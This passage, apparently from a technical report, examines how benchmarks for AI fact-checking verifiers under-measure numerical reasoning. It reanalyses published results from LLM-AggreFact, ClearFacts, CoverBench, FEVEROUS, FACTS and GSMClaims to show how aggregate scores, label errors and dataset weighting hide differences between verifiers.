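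How much this matters depends on how the model fails. Suppose 4% of the original claims needed calculation and GPT-4o-mini guessed on all of them. Half of its guesses would match the label by luck, so half of these claims would survive, compared with 79% of claims overall:

share after filtering = 4% × 0.50 / 0.79 = 2.5%

Calculation would look rarer than it is, but not dramatically so. The distortion would be much worse if the model rejected every total that did not appear in the document. In a dataset like RAGTruth, where only about 9% of claims are unsupported, it would then be wrong about nearly all the calculated totals:

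share after filtering = 4% × 0.09 / 0.79 = 0.5%

So a 0.5% share among the surviving traces could be consistent with 4% in the full set. Nobody has checked whether GPT-4o-mini behaved like this.

Wrong or debatable labels could also explain many of the disagreements. Seo and colleagues found such labels in the suite, and a careful model will often disagree with them. The much more capable GPT-6 Astra disagreed with the labels on 22% of the 495 claims that Do Rosario and Atef gave it. The two samples weight the datasets differently, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that difficulty was not the main reason for the disagreements. If so, the filter removed many claims with wrong or debatable labels, along with any hard ones.

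The filter also lets some bad reasoning through because it checks only the verdict. For example, a model can add two figures incorrectly and still reject a false total. The sample of 100 traces gives some reassurance, but if 1% of the traces involved arithmetic, the sample would contain about one of them.

### Why the audit doesn't measure arithmetic

None of the six patterns is arithmetic, including "step-by-step checking", which Rao and Callison-Burch define as the checking of procedural or sequential claims. GPT-4o-mini checked the recipe step in their example by finding the instructions in the document. This required no calculation, and the example could equally have gone under direct matching.

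A claim that needs arithmetic has no obvious category in the scheme. An annotator might label it synthesis, because the numbers come from different sentences, or direct matching, because the model quotes them. Therefore, 0.9% is neither an upper nor a lower limit on the share of claims that need arithmetic.

Rao and Callison-Burch nevertheless conclude that numerical reasoning is severely under-represented. Part of their case is indirect. Verifiers that do well on LLM-AggreFact perform close to chance on mathematical claims, and arithmetic errors were the most common kind made on those claims by the small verifier they trained on the traces. This shows that a verifier can score well on the suite without being able to calculate, but not how many of the suite's claims require calculation.

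Arithmetic is probably uncommon among the traces that passed the filter, though this is an inference from the patterns the readers chose to name. If 4% of the surviving claims had needed calculation, about 40 of the 1,000 traces would have involved it. The readers named step-by-step checking as a separate pattern even though it was rare, so they would probably have noticed a group of 40.

A direct count would take comparatively little work. Someone could draw 1,000 claims at random from the full 30,400, before any filtering, and mark each one that requires a calculation, a comparison of quantities or reasoning about dates. If 4% of the sample did, the margin of error would be about 1.2 percentage points.

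### More matches than traces

The audit's count of direct matching does not fit its other numbers. Rao and Callison-Burch describe the chart of the overall distribution as covering 24,100 traces, but it shows 27,988 instances of direct matching. If every trace had one main pattern, as in the reading by hand, no pattern could have more than 24,100 instances.

If each trace has only one pattern, the chart probably doesn't cover all 30,400 traces from before the filter. Direct matching would account for 92% of them, leaving about 2,400 for the other five patterns combined. Based on the sizes and label shares in *MiniCheck*, the ten original datasets contain about 5,850 unsupported development claims, few of which are outright contradictions. Most of these claims should fall under absence of evidence or scope mismatch, and they alone would account for more than twice the 2,400 traces left.

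Either the chart covers all 30,400 traces and a trace can show several patterns, or it covers the 24,100 and counts repeated matches within a trace, averaging 1.16 per trace. In both cases, it counts how often GPT-4o-mini matched a passage, not how many claims can be settled by matching alone.

The difference matters for calculation. To check that a theatre sold 105 tickets over two days, a model first has to find the 40 sold on Friday and the 65 sold on Saturday. Its trace would contain two direct matches, followed by an addition. Almost any claim about a document requires the verifier to find something in it, so a fair number of claims may require a further step even when the count of matches is high.

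The paper also doesn't explain how the patterns found in 1,000 traces became counts for the whole set. An automatic method must have sorted the traces, and its error rate is unknown. This hardly matters for a common pattern, but if the method wrongly assigned one trace in a hundred to a pattern reported at 0.9%, those errors could account for the entire figure.

Rao and Callison-Burch also acknowledge that all the traces come from one model, that the audit covers one suite, and that sorting reasoning into patterns involves judgement. The finding that step-by-step checking is rare would hold even with quite large errors. But the audit cannot support a precise figure for arithmetic, or a claim that most of the suite needs only matching.

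### Numerical claims in FEVEROUS and in political debates

A more direct count exists for FEVEROUS, a set of 87,026 claims that people wrote from Wikipedia. Aly, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed each writer either four consecutive sentences or a table, with tables twice as common. For claims based on a table, they encouraged writers to combine cells through comparisons, arithmetic and superlatives. A different annotator then checked each claim against Wikipedia and chose from six options the main challenge in verifying it.

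These annotators chose numerical reasoning as the main challenge for 8,827 claims, or about 10%. The category includes counting the cells of a table and working out from two birth dates which person is older, so it covers much of what this reference calls comparison and temporal reasoning. Because the annotators could choose only one main challenge per claim, they might have labeled a claim that needed both a sum and a search through several articles as a search problem. The share of claims that need numerical reasoning is therefore probably higher than 10%.

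Even so, the share is strikingly low given that the instructions asked for arithmetic and comparisons. The models that wrote the claims in LLM-AggreFact received no such instructions, so a share well above 10% seems unlikely there.

Each claim in FEVEROUS has a challenge label, so evaluators can score the numerical claims separately. The test portion contains 740 of them, enough to measure an accuracy of 80% to within about 3 points. But the verdicts on these claims may be less reliable than the rest. Aly and colleagues found that annotators sometimes gave opposite verdicts on claims that required counting many cells, because one of them had miscounted.

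Public debate contains many more numbers. *QuanTemp* (Venktesh, Anand and colleagues, 2024), which introduces a benchmark of numerical claims, reports that 36% of check-worthy claims in US presidential debates involve quantities. The figure comes from an analysis of 23,533 sentences from the general election debates of 1960 to 2016, a dataset described in *A Benchmark Dataset of Check-worthy Factual Claims* (2020). Over two years, 101 trained coders sorted the sentences into non-factual statements, unimportant facts and facts worth checking.

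Venktesh and colleagues compare the 36% with the 10% for FEVEROUS to argue that existing datasets neglect numerical claims. But the 36% is the share of claims that contain a quantity, while the 10% is the share whose main difficulty is reasoning with numbers. For example, a candidate's claim that 21 million people are unemployed contains a quantity, but a fact-checker can settle it by looking up the official figure.

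*AVeriTeC* (Schlichtkrull, Guo and Vlachos, 2023) contains 4,568 claims that 50 fact-checking organisations had examined. Annotators labelled each claim's type and the strategies the fact-checkers used, with more than one label allowed. Of all the claims, about 30% are numerical, and fact-checkers used numerical comparison on about 27%. To check one claim about a health commissioner's salary, for instance, they had to find the salaries of the commissioner, a governor, the vice president and Anthony Fauci, and compare them.

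Professional fact-checking therefore seems to require work with numbers far more often than the 10% for FEVEROUS suggests. The 27% may overstate the need for reasoning, since "numerical comparison" could include just checking the claimed figure against the official one. The share of numerical claims also fell over time, from 34% in the earliest portion of Schlichtkrull and colleagues' data, which ends in August 2020, to 22% in the latest, which ends in December 2021.

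| Collection | What the researchers counted | Share |
|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, within LLM-AggreFact | Traces that check a procedure or sequence | 0.9% |
| FEVEROUS | Claims whose main challenge is numerical reasoning | 10% |
| AVeriTeC | Claims that fact-checkers tested by numerical comparison | 27% |
| US presidential debates | Check-worthy claims that involve a quantity | 36% |

Such differences are large enough to change which verifier is the better choice. The invented verifiers A and B from the previous section score almost the same when 4% of claims need calculation, although B is much better at calculation. B leads by 79.7% to 77% when 10% of claims need it, and by 82.6% to 71.9% when 27% do.

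Not every suite should target political claims. LLM-AggreFact tests what language models write when they summarise documents and answer questions, and that text may well contain fewer calculations than political debates do. This difference becomes a problem when someone uses a score from one setting to choose a verifier for the other.

### Recalling a number and reasoning with one

A test suite can contain many numbers and still require almost no numerical reasoning. SimpleQA Verified has 1,000 short questions that models answer from memory. According to the *SimpleQA Verified* page from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, 22% of the answers are dates and 19% are numbers. The rest are people (20%), places (15%) and other answers (25%).

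Dates and numbers thus make up 41% of the answers. But when *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025) used a language model to classify the questions, the model marked only 3.7% as needing reasoning, such as calculating the difference between two dates, and 7.3% as needing several steps. Together, these groups cover at most 11% of the test.

Most of the numerical questions ask for a stored fact. One asks for the date of birth of the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim, and another asks how many games a basketball player appeared in during one season. Without tools, a model has to remember these answers because it cannot calculate them. Haas and colleagues report that models score almost perfectly once they can use tools such as web search, which is consistent with the questions testing memory.

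The 3.7% is only approximate. One question asks for the age gap between the painter George Frederic Watts and his first wife, Ellen Terry. Unless a model has memorized the gap, it has to subtract one birth date from the other, but the classifier labeled the question as multi-step and not as reasoning. It gave the reasoning label to a question about which drummer opened a particular taco restaurant.

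The share of dates was also a design decision. In the original SimpleQA, 32.8% of answers were dates, and 119 of its 4,326 questions asked when various Colombian municipalities were founded. Haas and colleagues reduced the share partly to avoid unfairly penalising models with a particular weakness, such as with dates. That is a reasonable aim for an overall score, but it also means that a weakness with dates lowers a model's score less.

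The grading also hides some arithmetic errors. Haas and colleagues replaced exact numerical answers with ranges, typically 1% either side for medium-sized quantities and 5% for very large ones, though small counts must still be exact. Allowing a range is sensible for a test of memory because sources often differ slightly. One question asks how long P. N. Bhagwati was Chief Justice of India, and the reference answer is 1 year and 161 days. A model gave the correct start and end dates, 12 July 1985 and 20 December 1986, but gave the difference as 1 year and 162 days. The original grading marked this answer wrong, but the new grading accepts it.

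## Breaking published scores into their parts

Scores on each part of a test suite show whether real verifiers can have the same overall score and still differ as much as the invented verifiers A and B. The clearest example comes from Seo and colleagues (2025), who tested MiniCheck-7B and twelve general language models on claims from fourteen datasets.

### ClearFacts and CoverBench

Seo and colleagues used three datasets in addition to the eleven in LLM-AggreFact, to cover harder claims and new subjects. SciFact contains claims about scientific findings, Hover contains claims that combine facts from several Wikipedia articles, and CoverBench contains complex claims, many of them about tables and figures.

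The researchers aimed for 100 claims from each LLM-AggreFact dataset and from SciFact, and 300 each from CoverBench and Hover, with equal numbers of supported and unsupported claims. They discarded claims that nobody could check as written, such as "Employees have 52 days to accept", which doesn't identify the employees or the offer, and claims that copied the document almost word for word. This left 1,749 claims. After checking the labels, they removed 159 ambiguous claims and corrected 117 wrong labels. The remaining 1,590 claims form a set called ClearFacts.

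*CoverBench* (Jacovi, Ambar and colleagues, 2024) is the most relevant benchmark here. It combines nine existing datasets and records what makes the claims in each one difficult.

| Source dataset | Subject | Calculation | Tables | Other difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FinQA | Finance | Yes | Yes | Several steps |
| MultiHiertt | Finance | Yes | Yes | Several steps, long documents |
| QRData | Statistics | Yes | Yes | Several steps, long documents, expert knowledge |
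| TACT | Various | Yes | Yes | Several steps |
| FEVEROUS | Wikipedia | Some claims | Yes | Several steps |
| TabFact | Wikipedia | No | Yes | Several steps |
| HybridQA | Wikipedia | No | Yes | Very long documents |
| ContractNLI | Law | No | No | Long documents, expert knowledge |
| PubMedQA | Biomedicine | No | No | Expert knowledge |

Five of the nine sources provide questions and correct answers but no false claims. For these, Jacovi and colleagues had three language models answer the questions, then turned the wrong answers into false claims. A false claim about a company's accounts may therefore contain a figure that a model actually got wrong.

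The benchmark contains 733 claims selected from about 7,000 candidates. The selection favoured claims that two mid-sized models could not guess without the document and claims on which those models disagreed. The documents average 3,500 tokens (a token is a word or part of a word). In the original tests, small models scored about as well as guessing, and the best model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had a macro F1 of 68.9.

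### Two verifiers that tie at 81.2

MiniCheck-7B and Qwen2.5 32B, a general language model, both have a macro F1 of 81.2 on ClearFacts. Qwen received instructions but no worked examples (zero-shot). The two models' scores on the four parts of ClearFacts differ widely.

| Part of ClearFacts | Claims | Share | MiniCheck-7B | Qwen2.5 32B | MiniCheck's lead | Lead × share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
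| LLM-AggreFact | 983 | 61.8% | 86.7 | 81.8 | +4.9 | +3.0 |
| CoverBench | 238 | 15.0% | 60.0 | 76.3 | −16.3 | −2.4 |
| Hover | 281 | 17.7% | 76.8 | 78.8 | −2.0 | −0.4 |
| SciFact | 89 | 5.6% | about 90 | 92.1 | about −2 | −0.1 |
| Whole set | 1,590 | 100% | 81.2 | 81.2 | 0.0 | +0.1 |

The last column shows how the gaps cancel. MiniCheck's lead on LLM-AggreFact is less than a third the size of its deficit on CoverBench, but LLM-AggreFact supplies about four times as many claims. The calculation is only approximate, because macro F1 for a whole set is not exactly the weighted mean of the scores on its parts. It still comes close, giving 81.1 for MiniCheck and 81.0 for Qwen. (The published sizes of the parts add up to 1,591, one more than the stated total.)

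The CoverBench gap is unlikely to be due to chance. If we treat the scores as plain accuracy, the margin of error on the difference between two verifiers is about 8 points for 238 claims, half the size of the gap. The lead on LLM-AggreFact also exceeds its margin of error of about 3 points. The differences on Hover and SciFact are small enough to be due to chance.

The tie depends on how many claims the researchers took from each dataset, and changing those numbers would have shifted the scores without making either verifier better or worse at checking a claim. If they had taken 100 claims each from CoverBench and Hover, as they did from the other datasets, MiniCheck would have led by more than 2 points. With twice as many CoverBench claims, it would have trailed by about 2.

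An overall score can also rise while performance on complex claims falls. When Seo and colleagues gave Qwen nine worked examples, its overall score rose from 81.2 to 83.9, but its score on CoverBench fell from 76.3 to 73.1. With the examples, OpenAI's o1 rose from 85.4 to 88.7 overall but fell from 81.9 to 78.5 on CoverBench. A change of 3 points on 238 claims could be noise, and about half of the models improved on CoverBench with the examples. Still, someone who saw only the overall scores would miss these possible declines.

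### How much of the gap concerns numbers

CoverBench differs from LLM-AggreFact in several ways besides calculation. Its tables are written as HTML, JSON or Markdown text, which MiniCheck may have trouble reading. Its documents are often long, and some claims require knowledge of law or medicine. Calculation is not a listed difficulty for four of its nine source datasets. The 16.3-point gap therefore measures a weakness on complex claims in general, and arithmetic may be only part of it.

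Qwen was also instructed to reason step by step before giving its verdict, so it could write out a sum, while MiniCheck gave its verdict directly. Qwen has more than four times as many parameters as MiniCheck.

Hover's claims require a verifier to combine facts from different articles, and MiniCheck comes within 2 points of Qwen on them. This suggests that combining facts from ordinary text doesn't account for most of the difference between the two verifiers. Other possible causes include calculation, tables, document length and expert knowledge.

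A training experiment by Seo and colleagues complicates this. They trained a verifier called ClearCheck on artificial claims that take several steps to verify. To create each claim, a language model takes a fact from a Wikipedia article, generates a question about it and answers it from another article. For instance, it might start with the fact that computers can execute programs, generate the question "What is a computer program?" and find the answer in the article on programs. After several rounds, it writes a claim that draws on the whole chain of facts. To produce unsupported claims, the researchers removed some of the articles or changed details in the claim.

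They trained one version of an 8-billion-parameter model on 57,000 examples from ANLI, an older dataset of claims written to fool language models. ClearCheck was trained on the same examples plus 25,200 of the artificial ones. The figures below are comparable only with one another, because they come from a separate table in the paper that gives somewhat different scores for MiniCheck from those above (59.3 on CoverBench, for example).

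| Part of ClearFacts | ANLI only | ClearCheck | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-AggreFact | 80.8 | 81.1 | +0.3 |
| SciFact | 86.5 | 87.5 | +1.0 |
| Hover | 75.6 | 81.0 | +5.4 |
| CoverBench | 58.5 | 66.0 | +7.5 |

ClearCheck's score improved most on CoverBench, even though its new training data linked facts between articles and did not specifically teach calculation. Small verifiers therefore probably struggle on CoverBench partly because they have trouble following several steps, whether or not the steps involve numbers. ClearCheck still scored 9 points below o1 on CoverBench, and arithmetic could explain some of that gap. Its overall score was 83.8 whether or not it wrote out its reasoning.

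The experiment also shows that LLM-AggreFact scores depend little on this kind of skill. Someone who tested the two versions only on that suite would have seen a 0.3-point gain and might reasonably have concluded that the extra training was useless.

Seo and colleagues report only one score for all of CoverBench, but each claim already has tags for its sources of difficulty, including calculation. A researcher could use these tags to compare table claims that need calculation with those that don't. A comparison of 238 claims would be imprecise, but the full set of 733 would allow a better one.

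### Label errors and ambiguous claims

When a score is broken down, a gap on a small part of a suite may come from bad labels. This is a serious concern, since about 16% of the claims that Seo and colleagues collected were mislabelled or ambiguous.

To find these claims without rereading everything, the researchers ran four general language models on the whole set and picked out the claims where at least one model disagreed with the human label. GPT-4o-mini then checked whether the reasoning behind each disagreement was complete, coherent and sound. Only 344 claims passed all three checks. Two of the paper's authors reviewed each one, spending about four minutes per claim, and at first agreed on only 52.4% of them. After a second round, they decided that the label was wrong in 117 cases, the model was wrong in 68 and the remaining 159 claims were ambiguous.

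Cleaning the data changed the ranking. The table shows the top six verifiers before cleaning, out of nine that the researchers compared without worked examples.

| Verifier | Score before cleaning | Rank before | Score after cleaning | Rank after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 76.0 | 1 | 86.0 | 1 |
| MiniCheck-7B | 73.4 | 2 | 81.2 | 5 |
| o1 | 72.7 | 3 | 85.4 | 2 |
| R1-Qwen2.5 32B | 70.8 | 4 | 82.9 | 3 |
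| R1-Llama3.3 70B | 69.7 | 5 | 81.7 | 4 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 68.9 | 6 | 81.2 | 6 |

MiniCheck and Qwen tie at 81.2 only on the cleaned labels. On the original labels, MiniCheck led by 4.5 points overall. But it already trailed by 12.1 points on CoverBench, 57.2 against 69.3, and cleaning widened that gap to 16.3. Label noise therefore affects the overall ranking, but it does not explain MiniCheck's weakness on complex claims.

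The cleaning procedure may have favoured the general models. Reviewers checked a label only if at least one of four general models had disagreed with it. If all four shared an annotator's mistake, the wrong label stayed, and MiniCheck lost a point if it had judged the claim correctly. Seo and colleagues left those four models out of the ranking to avoid bias, but closely related models remained. One was o1, which comes from the same company as the excluded o3-mini and may well make similar mistakes.

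The error rates also apply only to this sample. The researchers warn against extending them to the original datasets, because they had filtered out many unclear claims, balanced the labels and reviewed only the claims their procedure picked out.

In 16 of the ambiguous claims, or about 10%, the verdict depended on rounding or precision. For example, one document gives the average weight of an American man as 197.9 pounds, and the claim says "around 198 pounds". The reviewers classed this claim as ambiguous, though most readers would probably accept it.

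Of these 16 claims, MiniCheck accepted 5 and Qwen accepted 15. Neither is clearly right, but on a suite with many rounded figures, the verifier whose tolerance for rounding was closer to the annotators' would score higher. ClearFacts excludes ambiguous claims, so its scores do not reflect this difference.

### Numerical errors among the models' mistakes

The reviewers sorted the 68 confirmed model errors by type. In 47.1% the model had missed a detail of the claim, in 36.8% it had misread the evidence, and in 8.8% it had generalised too far. The remaining 7.3% (5 errors) were numerical.

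One of the five concerns a vaccine trial. The data list 14 people who received the vaccine, of whom 5 caught malaria, and 6 people who received a placebo, all of whom did. The claim puts the difference between the infection rates at 0.643, which is correct:

6/6 − 5/14 = 1 − 0.357 = 0.643

GPT-4o miscounted the rows for the vaccine group, finding 13 people instead of 14. It then correctly calculated 1 − 5/13 = 0.615, but the wrong count led it to reject a true claim.

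The 7.3% is a share of errors, not an error rate, so it does not show that numerical mistakes are a minor problem. The paper does not report how many claims needed calculation. If 5% did, models failed on those claims about one and a half times as often as on claims overall; if 15% did, they failed about half as often.

The count also leaves out any arithmetic mistake that the automated judge noticed, because human reviewers saw an error only if the judge had found the model's reasoning sound. All 68 errors came from the four general models, so they include none from the small verifier that did so badly on CoverBench. The five cases still show that large general models sometimes reject true claims because of a counting or calculation mistake, even when the rest of their reasoning looks convincing.

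### Standings on the LLM-AggreFact leaderboard

The public leaderboard for LLM-AggreFact also gives a separate score for each of its eleven datasets. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) recorded the standings on 15 November 2026, when the six highest averages belonged to recent models built to answer closed questions with probabilities.

| System | Average | AggreFact-CNN | MeetingBank | WiCE | REVEAL | ClaimVerify |
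|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| nimble-v4-max | 79.5 | 67.6 | 82.4 | 87.1 | 89.0 | 75.9 |
| Clef | 79.0 | 67.3 | 81.1 | 85.8 | 89.6 | 78.6 |
| Decider v1.2 | 78.7 | 65.5 | 80.3 | 87.1 | 90.3 | 75.8 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 78.7 | 67.2 | 83.7 | 83.9 | 90.9 | 76.9 |
| d1-ultra | 78.5 | 63.9 | 79.9 | 82.7 | 91.6 | 76.8 |
| nimble-v4 | 77.8 | 67.8 | 79.7 | 85.1 | 88.6 | 71.4 |

Each of the six systems in the table ranks first or ties for first among the six on at least one of the eleven datasets. The overall leader, nimble-v4-max, does so on only three, including a tie on WiCE. The best published system on AggreFact-CNN is FactCG-DeBERTa-L, an older verifier outside this group, which scores 70.1.

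Most of these differences are too small to rely on. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported test claims, so a different verdict on one of them changes balanced accuracy by almost 0.9 points, and FactCG's 2.3-point lead over nimble-v4 could come from three claims. Some labels are also wrong. In the sample that Seo and colleagues cleaned, at least 14 of the 47 AggreFact-CNN claims marked as unsupported turned out to be supported, so a high score on this dataset may partly reflect agreement with wrong labels.

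Hobbs and Hinson also tested their own system, GauntletScore, which breaks each claim into parts and combines the verdicts of three commercial models. It scored 79.5 on average, level with the leader, and 76.5 on AggreFact-CNN, well above FactCG. GauntletScore beat one of its component models, which the paper calls Reader A, by only 1.7 points on average, but on AggreFact-CNN it caught 33 of the 57 unsupported claims and Reader A caught 21. The errors that only GauntletScore caught were mostly single wrong details in otherwise correct summaries, such as two sides swapped or a wrong time or quantity. AI agents classified these errors without a human check, and both authors are founders of the company that sells the system.

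GauntletScore also has a rule that compares the numbers in a claim with those in the document. During the test, the rule rejected 136 claims, of which 29 were unsupported and 107 were supported, so it was wrong nearly four times out of five. This had almost no effect on the overall result:

unsupported claims caught: 29 / 6,488 = 0.45%

supported claims wrongly rejected: 107 / 22,832 = 0.47%

When all the claims are pooled, the two effects on balanced accuracy cancel to within about 0.01 points. The paper does not explain the 107 wrong rejections, but rounded or calculated figures are one likely cause.

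The leaderboard separates news summaries from council meetings and search answers, but it has no column for arithmetic or dates.

### Google's FACTS suite

Google's FACTS suite, published in December 2025, divides its overall score by where the model gets its knowledge. It tests the models that write answers, not verifiers. Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues (2025), in *The FACTS Leaderboard*, describe four parts:

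- Grounding tests whether a long answer keeps to a document in the prompt.
- Multimodal tests answers to questions about images.
- Parametric tests facts that the model must recall without any tools.
- Search tests questions that the model answers with a web search tool.

The overall FACTS Score is the unweighted mean of the four accuracies. Two models near the middle of the first ranking show how much this average can hide.

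| Model | FACTS Score | Grounding | Multimodal | Parametric | Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3 | 52.0 | 36.2 | 39.9 | 57.1 | 74.8 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 51.3 | 62.1 | 39.2 | 30.6 | 73.2 |

Claude and o3 differ by only 0.7 points overall, but Claude leads by 25.9 points on Grounding and o3 leads by 26.5 on Parametric. The 95% margins on these four scores are between 2 and 3.3 points, too small to explain the gaps. Claude would have been a much better choice for summarising a contract, and o3 for recalling facts without a search tool.

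An average can also hide a decline between versions of a model. Gemini 3 Pro had the highest FACTS Score in December 2025, 68.8, compared with 62.1 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google DeepMind's announcement, *FACTS Benchmark Suite* (2025), highlights large improvements on Search and Parametric. But the newer model scored lower on Grounding, 69.0 compared with 74.2.

The pattern continued after new models joined the leaderboard. According to The Aggregate Digest's newsletter *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview had the highest overall score in March 2026, at 67.7, and led on Search with 85.6. GPT-5.2 led on Grounding with 76.2, and Gemini 2.5 Pro still led on Multimodal with 46.9. The top overall score was lower than Gemini 3 Pro's in December, so the two sets of figures may not be strictly comparable.

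None of the four parts measures calculation separately. One Search question asks for the sum of the birth years of three boxers, whom the model has to identify from their Olympic records. A model could identify the wrong boxer, find the wrong year or add incorrectly, and each mistake would lower the Search score in the same way. Chart questions in Multimodal have the same problem, because a wrong answer may come from misreading the image or mishandling the numbers.

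### Skill slices

To separate such failures, researchers need to know which skills each question requires. In *Unearthing Skill-Level Insights for Understanding Trade-offs of Foundation Models*, Moayeri, Balachandran and colleagues (2024) labeled these skills automatically. They gave GPT-4o about 46,000 questions from twelve test suites, most of which include images, and asked it to solve each one in steps and name the skill each step used. They then grouped questions from different suites that required the same skill. After merging near-identical skill names, they had 332 groups of at least 100 questions, which they call skill slices.

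The models compared are now old, but the result is a useful precedent. GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Claude 3.5 Sonnet had overall accuracies within 0.4 points of one another. But Gemini was 18 points more accurate than the average of the other two at computing molar mass in chemistry, and 19 points less accurate at applying constitutional law.

These are the most extreme gaps from a search through hundreds of slices, so chance has probably exaggerated them. Suppose the three models were equally good at everything, with 60% accuracy, and every slice had 100 questions. Even if half of the variation came from questions being easy or hard for all three, the largest of 332 gaps for one model would be about 12 points by chance.

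A second experiment suggests that many of the differences are real. Moayeri and colleagues assigned each question to the model that did best on the relevant skills in all the other questions. Overall accuracy was about 3 points higher than that of the individual models, which would not have happened if the differences had been pure chance.

The skill labels also seem reliable. Three other models judged 94.1% of them relevant, and people who checked a sample of 640 accepted 95.7%. The labels were about as accurate on questions GPT-4o got wrong as on those it got right. For example, a model can correctly label a question as requiring subtraction and then subtract incorrectly.

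If the same holds for claim verification, an audit like Rao and Callison-Burch's could keep the claims that its model misjudged. With skill labels on the test claims, anyone who has a verifier's individual predictions could also work out its accuracy on each kind of reasoning. Hobbs and Hinson have already released GauntletScore's predictions for all 29,320 test claims.

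## Testing verifiers on claims that need arithmetic

The most direct way to find out whether a verifier can calculate is to test it only on claims that need calculation. Rao and colleagues did this in their April 2026 paper introducing ThinknCheck, a small verifier. ThinknCheck and MiniCheck-7B both scored above 77 on LLM-AggreFact but did little better than guessing on the arithmetic claims.

### GSMClaims

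The arithmetic test, GSMClaims, comes from GSM8K, a collection of school maths problems that OpenAI published in 2021. Rao and colleagues gave GPT-4o the problems and solutions from GSM8K's test set. For each problem, GPT-4o rewrote the facts as a short document, then wrote a true claim with the correct answer and a false claim with a plausible wrong answer that a common mistake would produce. This gave 2,634 claims, half of them true. The researchers read a sample of 100 and found them almost entirely accurate.

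One problem is about a woman called Janet, whose ducks lay 16 eggs a day. Janet eats 3, bakes with 4 and sells the rest for $2 each. The true claim is that Janet makes $18 every day at the farmers' market:

(16 − 3 − 4) × 2 = 18

A false claim might give the answer as $26, the result of forgetting to subtract the eggs used for baking. Neither 18 nor 26 appears in the document, so a verifier can't distinguish the true claim of $18 from the false one by matching words.

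An earlier test, *EQUATE* (2019), turned arithmetic word problems into 722 pairs of a text and a claim. In one, Gary has $73 and spends $55 on a pet snake, and the true claim is that Gary has $18 left. The wrong answers were random numbers, so a model could reject some for being far too large or too small. Plausible wrong answers are harder to reject this way.

Because the claims come in pairs, a verifier that rejects every figure it can't find in the document scores exactly 50%, the same as guessing. If a verifier can solve a share s of the problems and has no skill on the rest, its expected accuracy is:

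accuracy = s + (1 − s) / 2 = (1 + s) / 2

A score of 60% would thus mean that the verifier can solve about 20% of the problems.

### ThinknCheck and its variants

ThinknCheck is a version of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 billion parameters. Rao and colleagues trained it to write a short explanation before each verdict, using the same 24,100 GPT-4o-mini explanations as the audit of reasoning patterns. They also trained a variant that gives only the verdict, and another, ThinknCheck-Science, with 398 extra examples from GSMClaims and 614 from SciFact.

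| Verifier | LLM-AggreFact | SciFact | GSMClaims |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiniCheck-7B | 77.4 | 50.0 | 51.3 |
| ThinknCheck | 78.1 | 64.7 | 52.2 |
| ThinknCheck without reasoning | 57.5 | 21.7 | 49.4 |
| ThinknCheck-Science | 79.2 | 66.4 | 61.0 |

The scores are balanced accuracy, except on GSMClaims, where they are plain accuracy.

By the formula above, MiniCheck can solve about 3% of the problems and ThinknCheck about 4%. The margin of error for 2,634 independent claims is about 1.9 points, so MiniCheck's result is indistinguishable from guessing and ThinknCheck's is only just better than guessing.

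If 4% of the claims in LLM-AggreFact were like those in GSMClaims, perfect arithmetic would raise ThinknCheck's accuracy there by only 1.9 points.

ThinknCheck's slim lead over MiniCheck on LLM-AggreFact is weak evidence that it is the better verifier. ThinknCheck was trained on the suite's development portion, so it had seen claims similar to those in the test, while MiniCheck's training data came from elsewhere. ThinknCheck's familiarity with the suite did not help it on GSMClaims.

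Writing out the reasoning didn't help much on GSMClaims either, raising the score by only 2.8 points, compared with 20.6 on LLM-AggreFact. The 20.6-point gain probably exaggerates the value of reasoning, because the variant without it did suspiciously badly. AlignScore, an older verifier about a third of the size, scores 70.4 on LLM-AggreFact without writing any reasoning, and the ClearCheck verifier of Seo and colleagues did equally well with and without it.

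Rao and colleagues also trained ThinknCheck further with reinforcement learning, rewarding it only for correct verdicts in the right format. This lowered its score on LLM-AggreFact from 78.1 to 74.2. The model had drifted towards answering yes whenever a claim reused the document's phrases. The training lasted only 400 steps, and a different reward might have worked better.

### Whether the extra examples taught arithmetic

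ThinknCheck-Science's 61.0% on GSMClaims corresponds to solving about 22% of the problems, up from 4%. Its score on LLM-AggreFact rose by 1.1 points, so the extra training did no visible harm to general verification.

However, Rao and colleagues do not say that they kept the 398 training examples out of the test. They describe the examples as coming from GSMClaims, and GSMClaims already uses nearly all of GSM8K's test portion, which has 1,319 problems. If the test still included all 2,634 claims, about 15% of them were claims the model had trained on. A model that had memorised those and was no better than before on the others would score:

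0.151 × 100 + 0.849 × 52.2 = 59.4%

That would account for 7.2 of the 8.8 points gained. Complete memorisation is unlikely, since the model saw each example only once in training, but even partial memorisation would inflate the score.

Removing only the 398 claims might not be enough. If the model had trained on the claim that Janet makes $18, it could reject the claim of $26 without calculating anything. A clean test would exclude every problem that contributed to the training data. Until someone runs one, the 61.0% is weak evidence that a few hundred examples can teach a small verifier arithmetic. MiniCheck and the original ThinknCheck did not train on GSMClaims examples, so this doubt does not affect their scores.

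### Types of error

Rao and colleagues sorted ThinknCheck's mistakes by type, and Rao and Callison-Burch give further figures for what appears to be the same model under another name. In 43.2% of the errors on GSMClaims, the model understood the problem but got the arithmetic wrong. One example is the claim about Janet's $18, which the model wrongly rejected. In another 25.0%, the model was overcautious and rejected a claim because the document did not state every part of it. In 22.7%, it failed to combine information from several sentences.

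Errors on the other datasets followed a different pattern. On SciFact, overcaution caused 41.4% of the errors, and confusion about negation or time caused 32.8%. On LLM-AggreFact, the most common mistake was word matching, or accepting a claim because its words resembled the document's, which happened on 5.3% of all claims. Failure to combine information came next, at 4.6%. In GSMClaims, word matching accounted for only 3.9% and confusion about negation or time for 0.9%. A developer who studied only the errors on LLM-AggreFact would therefore work on word matching, which would barely help with arithmetic.

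ThinknCheck was wrong on about 1,260 of the 2,634 claims, and about 540 of those errors (43.2%) were arithmetic. That share probably understates the problem with calculation. If a model rejects a correct total because the document does not state it, the error may count as overcaution, although the model should have done the sum. A model that calculates wrongly can also give the right verdict, for example by rejecting a false total that differs from its own wrong one, and an analysis of errors then misses the mistake.

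### The conflicting SciFact scores

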